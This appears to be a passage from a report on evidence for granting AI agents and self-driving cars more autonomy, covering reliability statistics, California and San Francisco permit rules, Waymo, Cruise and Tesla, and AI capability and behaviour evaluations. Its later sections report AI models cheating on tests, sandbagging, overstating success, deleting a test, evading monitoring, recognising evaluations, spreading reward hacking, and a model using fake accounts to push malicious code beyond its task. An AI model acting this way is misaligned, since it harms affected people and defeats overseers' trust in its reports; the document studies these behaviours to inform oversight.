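Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a smaller change, from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and want to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 in summer. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4%.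 Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and collecting more winter scenarios soon stops helping.

Both calculations assume that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one. This may be true when a firm offers its invoice agent to more customers in the same industry. It is clearly false when the firm removes the clerk, because that change makes the setting more dangerous. Evidence from the old setting can therefore help justify more exposure, but it is much weaker support for more autonomy.

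A large total can also include very few cases of a particular kind. If 9,900 of 10,000 clean payments were routine and 100 were in a foreign currency, the upper limit on the failure rate for foreign payments is about 3%. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that estimates the failure probability separately for each situation. A firm could do the same and let the agent pay routine invoices alone while the clerk keeps checking the foreign ones.

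### New models

Replacing the model raises the same question as moving to a new city, and Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for both. Any single update can make a system worse, so a long run of improving versions does not prove that the latest one is better. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider it too expensive to repeat full road testing before every software update. They would start from a well-supported expectation that the car is safe enough, then strengthen that expectation with operating data.

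Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a firm can gather about any one version. If the invoice agent makes 20,000 payments a month and its vendor changes the model every month, no version will have more than 20,000 clean payments, so an incident rate of about one in 6,700 remains plausible. A firm that needs stronger evidence has to keep the same model for longer or show that the new one is no worse, for example by running both on the same old invoices.

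### Cases that resemble each other

The rule of three applies to independent cases. Suppose all 10,000 clean payments went to the same 40 suppliers, and the agent reads either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or all of them wrongly. The firm has then tested only 40 independent cases, and the agent could still misread the invoices of about 7% of new suppliers.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate what happens when an assessor suspects that failures cluster. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. A run of tests without observed failures first raises the assessor's confidence in that claim but, if it goes on long enough, lowers it, because the assessor then has to take seriously the possibility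 that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed. In a related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they find that assuming independence makes little difference at first, but after enough tests without failures it can give the most optimistic answer consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs.

The result is less discouraging for software that may have no faults. If the assessor is 70% confident that it has none and puts a 10% chance on clustering, then in the worst case, more clean tests of the same kind raise confidence towards 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, but never above it. In some cases, a few scattered failures eventually justify more confidence than no failures would, because they show that the tests can produce a failure.

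### Incidents that nobody records

If only one serious mistake in ten comes to light, 10,000 payments without a known mistake prove no more than 1,000 thoroughly checked payments without one. In general, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), where d is the share of mistakes that people detect and report. If d is zero, the record proves nothing. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey with no reported burglaries, which is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

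An incident-free trigger makes this worse, because everyone who wants the promotion has a reason not to report incidents. A clerk who flags a wrong payment may delay the whole team by three months. The firm can protect the measure by having an auditor check a random sample, and it can estimate d by planting wrong invoices and counting how many are detected.

The evidence needed after an incident can also depend on how the log describes it. Salako and Muhammad analyse a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can then make an enormous difference. In one comparison, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew only that it had failed needed roughly ten billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence.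 An assessor who knew the type of failure, and could justify a minimum rate for each type, needed about ten trillion.

If the assessor knew the type of error but could justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number was enough. A good monitor's rare errors might then all be false alarms, so a single missed danger would be almost impossible for it but quite likely for a bad monitor. Likewise, if an invoice log records only "payment error", an agent that paid a fraudster could regain its permissions far too easily.

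### Attackers who wait

The rule of three assumes that mistakes happen at random, but a fraudster chooses when to act. Someone who plans to rob the invoice firm can register as a supplier, send genuine invoices for six months and change the bank details in the week after the clerk stops checking. The agent's record during those six months would be clean whether or not it can spot the trick, so for this risk the evidence ratio is exactly 1, and a longer wait would not change it. A clean record under checking is also no evidence against a model that behaves well only while people are checking it.

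The firm can simulate the attack before the gate by sending the agent changed bank details and checking whether it queries them. It should also cap what any one supplier can receive in the first months without the clerk, and restart the count of clean payments from zero.

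## Self-driving permits: miles, crash rates and readiness reviews

California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014, and its rules now have three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, then tests them with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally deploys them commercially to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a company may move to the next stage, based partly on whether it has driven a minimum number of test miles.

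### California's rules of April 2026

California's DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase with light vehicles and 500,000 with heavy ones. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets a lower minimum of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles such as campus shuttles. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of its 500,000 miles in other states if conditions there are comparable and it submits the reports that California would require.

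The miles only entitle a company to apply. The company must also describe its safety case, including the evidence on malfunctions, the limits of a system working as designed, the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case. After industry objected, the agency dropped a plan to make companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, so it now sees the case when a company applies or when the agency requests it.

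California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists later changes that require a new application and more test miles with a safety driver, which is 25,000 miles for most light vehicles and 250,000 for heavy ones. These changes include a new type of road, a new area, different hours, a different vehicle model and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, objected that adding a few local roads or changing the hours could require a truck company to drive another 250,000 test miles. The objection is reasonable for local roads, but daytime driving provides no evidence about how a truck drives at night.

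A bigger gap is that the same document treats adding vehicles as a basic update. A company could go from 20 cars to 2,000, increasing its exposure 100-fold, without driving any more test miles.

### Where the numbers came from

The DMV set the 50,000-mile requirement using test data from companies whose driverless testing it had already approved. For trucks, it looked at how far fleets had driven in other states and allowed for trucks' higher speeds and longer routes. These data show what mileage successful applicants could reach, but not how many unsafe companies would also reach it.

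Commenters disagreed about the mileage thresholds. Knight-Swift, a trucking company, argued that 500,000 miles were too few to compare driverless trucks with ordinary ones. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, called the thresholds arbitrary and potentially wasteful and wanted the DMV to judge each case separately. Aurora, another developer, said that mileage is not a reliable sign of safety and that the decision should rest on the safety case. The developer Plus accepted mileage as one indicator among several.

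The California DMV kept the mileage minimums. It answered that the miles give it enough data to compare a company's performance with the claims in its safety case, and that it does not rely on mileage alone. That is a reasonable use for a minimum, but the decision still depends on how the DMV judges the data, and the rules set no pass mark for that.

Two members of the public suggested holding a public hearing after more than three accidents, with suspension as a possible result. The DMV refused to adopt a fixed count. Three accidents would be alarming over 50,000 miles but excellent over 50 million. A limit on accidents per mile would avoid that problem, but the DMV did not adopt one either.

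### What 50,000 miles can show

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The chance that an average driver covers 50,000 miles without a fatal crash is roughly

(1 − 0.000000012)^50,000 ≈ 99.94%.

For a driver ten times worse, it is 99.4%. The evidence ratio is therefore 1.005, and a 10% risk that the system is unsafe would fall only to 9.95%. This is why RAND's estimate is as high as 275 million miles.

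Less serious crashes are more informative because they happen more often. The table uses national rates of 75 injuries and 132 property-damage crashes per 100 million miles.

| Record without | Miles | Average driver achieves it | Driver ten times worse achieves it | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 50,000 | 99.94% | 99.4% | 1.005 |
| An injury | 50,000 | 96.3% | 68.7% | 1.4 |
| A property-damage crash | 50,000 | 93.6% | 51.7% | 1.8 |
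| A death | 500,000 | 99.4% | 94.2% | 1.06 |
| An injury | 500,000 | 68.7% | 2.4% | 29 |

Half a million miles without an injury would be good evidence that a truck is not ten times worse than a human driver, although nearly a third of average drivers would fail the test. But California does not require companies to complete their miles without crashes. A company that crashes several times can still complete the required 50,000 miles, so the mileage by itself has an evidence ratio of about 1. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 50 days.

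The miles are more useful for finding common faults. If a car misreads temporary traffic lights once every 10,000 miles on average, the fault has a 99% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles. If it misreads them once every 100,000 miles, the chance is 39%. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in those 50,000 miles could still occur as often as once every 16,700 miles or so. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a month would have about 240 cases a month.

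California's DMV used to collect reports of disengagements, which are occasions when the car's software or its safety driver ends self-driving mode. Companies objected that many disengagements are routine or precautionary, and the DMV agreed to stop collecting them. During testing with a safety driver, companies now report only takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably, and each company decides which takeovers qualify. This filters out many uninformative takeovers, but it arguably also excludes cases where a driver takes over because a system with no malfunction has misjudged a cyclist.

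Hard braking may reveal some of those cases. Companies must report each time a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Unlike with takeovers, no one has to judge what caused these events.

The DMV has better evidence at the second gate than at the first. At the first gate, it has to infer how a car will drive alone from miles in which a person could correct it. By the second, the company has logged 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, so the record reflects the autonomy the car will have after deployment. Deployment mostly changes the number of cars and passengers.

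### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reviews each new combination of software and hardware before it goes on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria the company uses. The review covers a software update even if the car's permit does not change.

One criterion tests how well the car avoids collisions that other road users start. Waymo sorts the test scenarios into groups and compares the car in each group with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. Each group has a minimum passing score. This standard is stricter than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

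Another criterion is the predicted number of collisions of each severity per million miles. Waymo combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would otherwise have happened, and compares the result with an adjusted rate for human drivers. It also checks whether the new version does worse than earlier ones and considers how many cars it plans to deploy.

Deaths are too rare for this method to assess, so a separate criterion focuses on situations that could cause severe injuries. Waymo lists the ones it can foresee, tests the car in them and tracks how often it discovers new ones. If it keeps finding new ones, the list is probably far from complete. Other criteria set targets for stops that block traffic, obedience to road rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists.

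The review requires much better evidence than a mileage count, because a company could drive 50,000 quiet miles without meeting most of these situations. Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method is enough and that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number. Waymo therefore has to weigh the results of different assessments, some of them qualitative, against each other.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is as a trigger, because it has detailed measures but no published thresholds, and the company that wants to launch does the measuring. The paper deliberately gives no numerical targets, and proposes that industry and regulators agree on minimum benchmarks once they have settled which measures to use.

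Waymo compares its predictions with what happens after deployment, which allows a later check on its approach. A regulator could make that check independent by asking for the predicted crash rates before launch. If the actual rates were much higher, the regulator would have a reason to distrust the next prediction.

### San Francisco's proposal

San Francisco has little control over the self-driving cars on its streets because the state issues the permits. The county transportation authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025) proposes five stages: testing with a driver, a driverless pilot without fares, and three commercial stages. Each driverless stage limits fleet size, and the early ones also restrict speed, hours, roads and weather.

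| To enter | Miles needed so far | Cars allowed per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Stops over two minutes, per 100 million miles | First responders obstructed, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 50 | Mainly low-density areas, evenings | 500,000 | 7,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | Mainly low-density areas, evenings | 167,000 | 3,000 |
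| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings | 25,000 | 400 |
| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | Few or no limits | 12,500 | 200 |

At every gate the company must also stay below 132 property-damage crashes, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. SFCTA calls these figures placeholders, taken from national averages, and suggests that a final version might use local rates or rates for attentive drivers. A company that exceeds a limit may go on provisional status, return to an earlier stage or lose its permit. The regulator decides after considering how serious the incident was and who caused it, and should justify and document the decision.

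Stops and obstructions are common enough to measure within months. They mostly harm people who are not paying for the ride, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, so ticket sales would not reflect them. But a low number of stops is only an indirect sign of safety, because a company could reduce stops by making its cars keep moving when they cannot reliably identify what is in front of them.

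To get better data on such events, the state now requires reports of cars that get stuck. It also requires companies that have deployed to report their mileage every quarter, which earlier deployment permits did not. It was less receptive to firefighters' and police officers' need to see what a car is doing. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, complained that the revised draft no longer required a signal that emergency workers could read from outside the car. The DMV answered such objections by saying that vehicle design is a federal matter.

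### The simulated company

To show how the system would work, SFCTA simulated a company called Omicron. It tests with safety drivers for about 22 months and starts a driverless pilot in October 2023 with 170 cars. The next month one of them has a property-damage crash. Omicron has driven only 309,000 driverless miles by the end of the quarter, so its rate is

1 / 309,000 × 100 million ≈ 324 crashes per 100 million miles,

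well over the limit of 132. It goes on provisional status, under which it must report a lower rate every quarter until it is back under the limit. It gets there in May 2024 and enters the first commercial stage in October.

The regulator can learn very little from that alarm. A company exactly as safe as the average driver would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such crash in 309,000 miles. Any single crash puts a company over the limit until it has driven about 758,000 miles. Omicron's rate then falls as it keeps driving without another crash, whether or not it has fixed anything. This is tolerable because provisional status is mild, but it would not be if exceeding the limit automatically returned a company to the previous stage.

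The limit works better at the gate itself, where it allows one property-damage crash in exactly a million miles. A company that crashes half as often as the average driver has an 86% chance of passing, and one that crashes twice as often has a 26% chance, so the evidence ratio is 3.3. The ratio would be lower if a company that failed could keep driving until its rate fell below the limit. Stopping boundaries like those in drug trials would deal with that.

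Omicron spends one quarter in the first commercial stage and more than two years in the second. A cluster of crashes in the second stage temporarily pushes its property-damage and injury rates over the limits. After those rates recover, its rate of stops in traffic lasting over two minutes still has to fall from 15,500 to below 12,500 per 100 million miles. This requirement alone delays its promotion from October 2025 to April 2027.

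By the end of 2032, Omicron has driven 220 million driverless miles, with 257 property-damage crashes, 140 injuries and no deaths. At the death rate the proposal uses for average drivers, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. The death limit therefore starts to provide meaningful evidence only years after the last gate.

The simulation shows that a regulator could run the system, but not that the system would stop an unsafe company. SFCTA gave Omicron crash rates close to the national averages, so it was likely to pass eventually. The authority could use the same software to simulate a thousand dangerous companies and count how many reach each stage. That would provide the missing half of the evidence ratio with very little extra work.

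### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had already passed California's permit stages when its worst crash occurred. It received the first permit for driverless testing in parts of San Francisco in 2020, and in August 2023 the state allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

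Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a collision. This usually makes sense because a stopped car blocks traffic, but here it was wrong because a person was under the car. A limit on stops in traffic would encourage the same behaviour, so a regulator that sets such a limit should also test what the cars do when someone may be underneath.

Cruise met the DMV the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had relied on the video to show what had happened, had internet trouble in some meetings, and did not point out the events themselves. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation,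 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Crash rates alone would not have justified the suspension. One serious injury in five million driverless miles, for example, is a rate of 20 per 100 million, far below San Francisco's proposed limit of 75. The DMV had to consider how the woman was injured and whether it could trust the company's account. Any trigger based on incidents that the company itself reports depends on the same trust.

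The 2026 rules strengthen the DMV's position in some ways. It may suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit if a company submits misleading information in any document. Cars must also keep their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. However, the events Cruise failed to mention happened after the collision. The DMV can request more, but it dropped its proposed deadlines of 72 hours and ten days for answering its enquiries. It now expects a reply within a reasonable time. After a serious injury, a company should have to hand over the complete recording at once, including what happened after the impact.

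### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose pay award depends partly on reaching a million robotaxis, announced on X that Tesla had begun offering some rides without a monitor in the car. He gave no mileage or crash rate in the post to support the decision. Texas, unlike California, had not set a minimum number of test miles.

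Tesla publishes crash rates for customers' cars that use Full Self-Driving, and they compare well with national averages. But those cars have a driver who must be ready to take over, so the rates are poor evidence of how safe a car would be with nobody to correct it. The monitors' records would be more relevant, particularly if Tesla reported how often a monitor intervened and what the car would probably have done otherwise.

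Tesla was more cautious in how it introduced the change. It began with a few unmonitored cars among many monitored ones and planned to raise their share over time. Like a software canary, this allows a comparison between monitored and unmonitored cars in the same city over the same months. If Tesla published the results, outsiders could judge whether removing the monitors had made rides more dangerous, at least for common incidents.

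### Waymo's crash record

The strongest published evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, which has driven far more miles than any permit requires. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million fully autonomous miles through March 2026 and compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The comparison includes crashes that were other people's fault.

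Waymo's online dashboard shows 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. If the estimate for human drivers is right, a count of three is statistically consistent with a reduction of about 82% to 99%.

Waymo chose the methods and calculated the results, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed. The same article mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The record is therefore much stronger evidence for putting more cars on similar roads than for sending them onto unfamiliar ones.

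The total mileage is also too small for a precise comparison of deaths, since human drivers would have had only about 2.6 over the same distance at the national rate. Atlanta, the newest city, has little data of its own. It accounts for 5.4 million of the miles, and human drivers would have had only about one serious crash over that distance if the roads there are as dangerous as in Waymo's other cities.

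## Capability and behaviour evaluations

Mileage and incident-free records take months or years to build up, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. Evaluations are quicker because testers can observe a model in prepared situations before anyone depends on it. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and behaviour evaluations test what it tends to do. A model can do well on a capability evaluation and badly on a behaviour evaluation.

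### From a harm scenario to a threshold

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a criminal with little training break into a bank's payment system. The developer writes down the scenario and works out which steps such a criminal could not manage alone. It then picks tasks to stand for those steps, such as finding a security hole in a copy of the bank's software and writing code that exploits it. To get the model's best performance on these tasks, testers switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, give it the tools a real attacker would have and let it try many times.

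The developer also needs a threshold. If it thinks the model would really help the criminal once it could solve half the tasks, it might set the threshold at 35%. That margin allows for ability the testers failed to bring out and for improvements between tests.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe pairing each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must also reach a set level, and a developer that can't manage this should pause. When they scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, all 12 got less than 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. A developer can therefore run excellent tests without having agreed which score would trigger action.

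Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a worked example. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is being able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had not reached the second threshold, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the model in two versions. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available to vetted organisations. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic left a wider safety margin in Fable's filters, so they block some harmless requests.

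People usually reach the final verdict by weighing several kinds of evidence. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It relied mainly on the model's strong performance on one research task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. A trigger that depends on such a verdict should specify who gives it, because another group could reasonably reach a different verdict from the same evidence.

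### Low scores

A developer needs safeguards if a model scores high on a test of dangerous ability, and can release it without them if it scores low. A model is unlikely to score high by accident, but it might score low either because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to elicit it.

Suppose that harmless models always score low, and that testers bring out the dangerous ability in only half of the models that have it. A low score is then twice as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, an evidence ratio of 2, and it lowers a 10% risk that the model is dangerous to 5.3%. If better testers bring out the ability in 95% of dangerous models, the ratio is 20 and the risk falls to 0.6%. Careless testing makes the model look safer, so a developer in a hurry has little reason to pay for another month of it. In a drug trial, by contrast, careless work often hurts the sponsor,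 because the drug fails to show a benefit.

Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were too easy to provide one. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also drew on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic. When a test is too easy to set an upper limit, the developer needs harder tasks or should assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

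A model might deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that a model has stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

Cheating can raise a model's evaluation scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from a file in the test system. The strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning.

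This error makes a model look more capable than it is. That is cautious for a safeguard trigger, because the developer applies safeguards earlier than the model's real ability requires, but dangerous for a release trigger. A firm might promote its invoice agent for scoring 95% on a set of old invoices when the agent had found last year's ledger and copied the answers.

### Ability and autonomy

Even a genuine high score would not justify autonomy. A more able agent makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage when something goes wrong. Suppose the current invoice agent makes one serious mistake in 100,000 payments, at an average cost of £5,000. The firm then switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes. But when the bank blocks a payment, the new model can find a manager's password in an old email and use it to lift the block. It does this once in a million payments, at an average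 cost of £100,000.

| Expected harm per million payments | Current agent | More able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | £50,000 | £25,000 |
| Overriding the bank's block | £0 | £100,000 |
| Total | £50,000 | £125,000 |

An accuracy test would show only the improvement in the first row. The Decoder reports a similar warning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that more capable models could do more harm and find ways of cheating that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often than before.

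In July 2026, AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the safeguards used in Anthropic's public models were off for the test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A much weaker model could hardly have done this, however reckless it was. Although the test was meant to measure capability, its most useful result for anyone considering giving the model more autonomy was how the model behaved.

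### Gray Swan's tracker

Behaviour evaluations give an agent a task and an opportunity to do it the wrong way. Testers then check whether it cheated, lied or did something it had no permission to do. They can't rely only on asking the agent. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated, and that when asked afterwards, they acknowledged it was wrong less than half the time. AISI had another AI model read the full record of each attempt to find cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

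In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model.

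A buyer can use these differences. An agent that cheats in half of such runs should not pay invoices alone, but it is much harder to decide that one that cheats in 4.1% should. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could pass a gate with a 5% limit by luck. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but it would be a terrible choice for a firm whose work resembles that scenario. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, it could still cheat in up to 12% of similar situations, according to the rule of three. Gray Swan publishes results for each type of environment, which are probably more useful for a gate than the average.

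The ranking also depends on which danger is being measured. Google's newest models do worse than OpenAI's on cheating but are among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anyone can send the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions, so the firm would need to look at both results.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the test harder to game. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

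Few firms would lose much money to a deleted cache file, so cheating on small tasks matters mainly as a proxy for more serious misconduct. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such a model is likely to cause worse trouble when the stakes rise. There is some support for this in Anthropic research, mentioned by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

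A good result may not hold when the agent's surroundings change, though. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the next stage replaces one invoice agent with a team, the firm should repeat the test with the whole team.

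### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators who rely on a behaviour test assume that the agent will act the same way in deployment, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

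An unsafe model that recognises only some tests can do nearly as much damage to the evidence ratio as one that recognises them all, which brings it down to 1. Suppose an unsafe agent misbehaves in 5% of runs when it thinks the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, independently each time, its chance of getting through 100 of them cleanly is

[1 − 0.05 × (1 − a)]^100

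The table assumes that a safe agent always passes and that the risk beforehand is 10%.

| Share of runs recognised | Unsafe agent passes | Evidence ratio | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 169 | 0.07% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 12.6 | 0.9% |
| 96% | 81.9% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

At 96%, only about four of the 100 runs test anything. The firm would need about 2,600 runs to get the evidence it expected from 100.

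That row is a worst case for Mythos 5.2, because a model can recognise a possible test without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than whether the model recognises tests. If a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, its results are trustworthy even if it recognises every test. cheema criticises Anthropic for measuring how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of tests but giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

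A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would at work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. A model that believes nobody is real may behave worse than usual. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right for a gate, because test recognition mostly undermines good results, and a firm that also excuses bad results has no evaluation evidence left on which to base its decision.

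Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better in such tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models have improved through training or have become better at noticing tests. A developer could not tell which from the pass rate alone, because it would be the same in either case.

### Realistic tests, real use and internal readings

One reply is to make tests harder to tell from real work. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design. A sealed network is safer but probably looks more like a test. The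 invoice firm has an easier job because it can take last month's real invoices, change the bank details on a few and give them to the agent in a copy of its normal system.

Another method is to study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. One agent deleted a software test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Agents have less reason to suspect that they are being evaluated during ordinary work, and the sample shows what they do with the permissions they already have. It cannot show what they would do with more, and the harm may be done by the time anyone reads the record. A firm can use such a sample to decide whether to keep an agent at its current stage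 or return it to an earlier one, but it needs other evidence before granting new permissions, such as access to its bank account.

The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic gave an investigator interpretability tools, which read this activity, to examine records from a model's behaviour tests. A judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. According to cheema, the readings linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This method can detect suspicions that the model never writes down. But the model might have made the same choice without that awareness. A developer could check by weakening the internal signal for "this is a test", running the same scenarios again and comparing the misconduct rates. If the rates hardly differ, the developer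 can mostly trust the original clean results again.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about which measure of capability should trigger a slowdown in AI development. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

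Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and gives the next three words, as they actually appear, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

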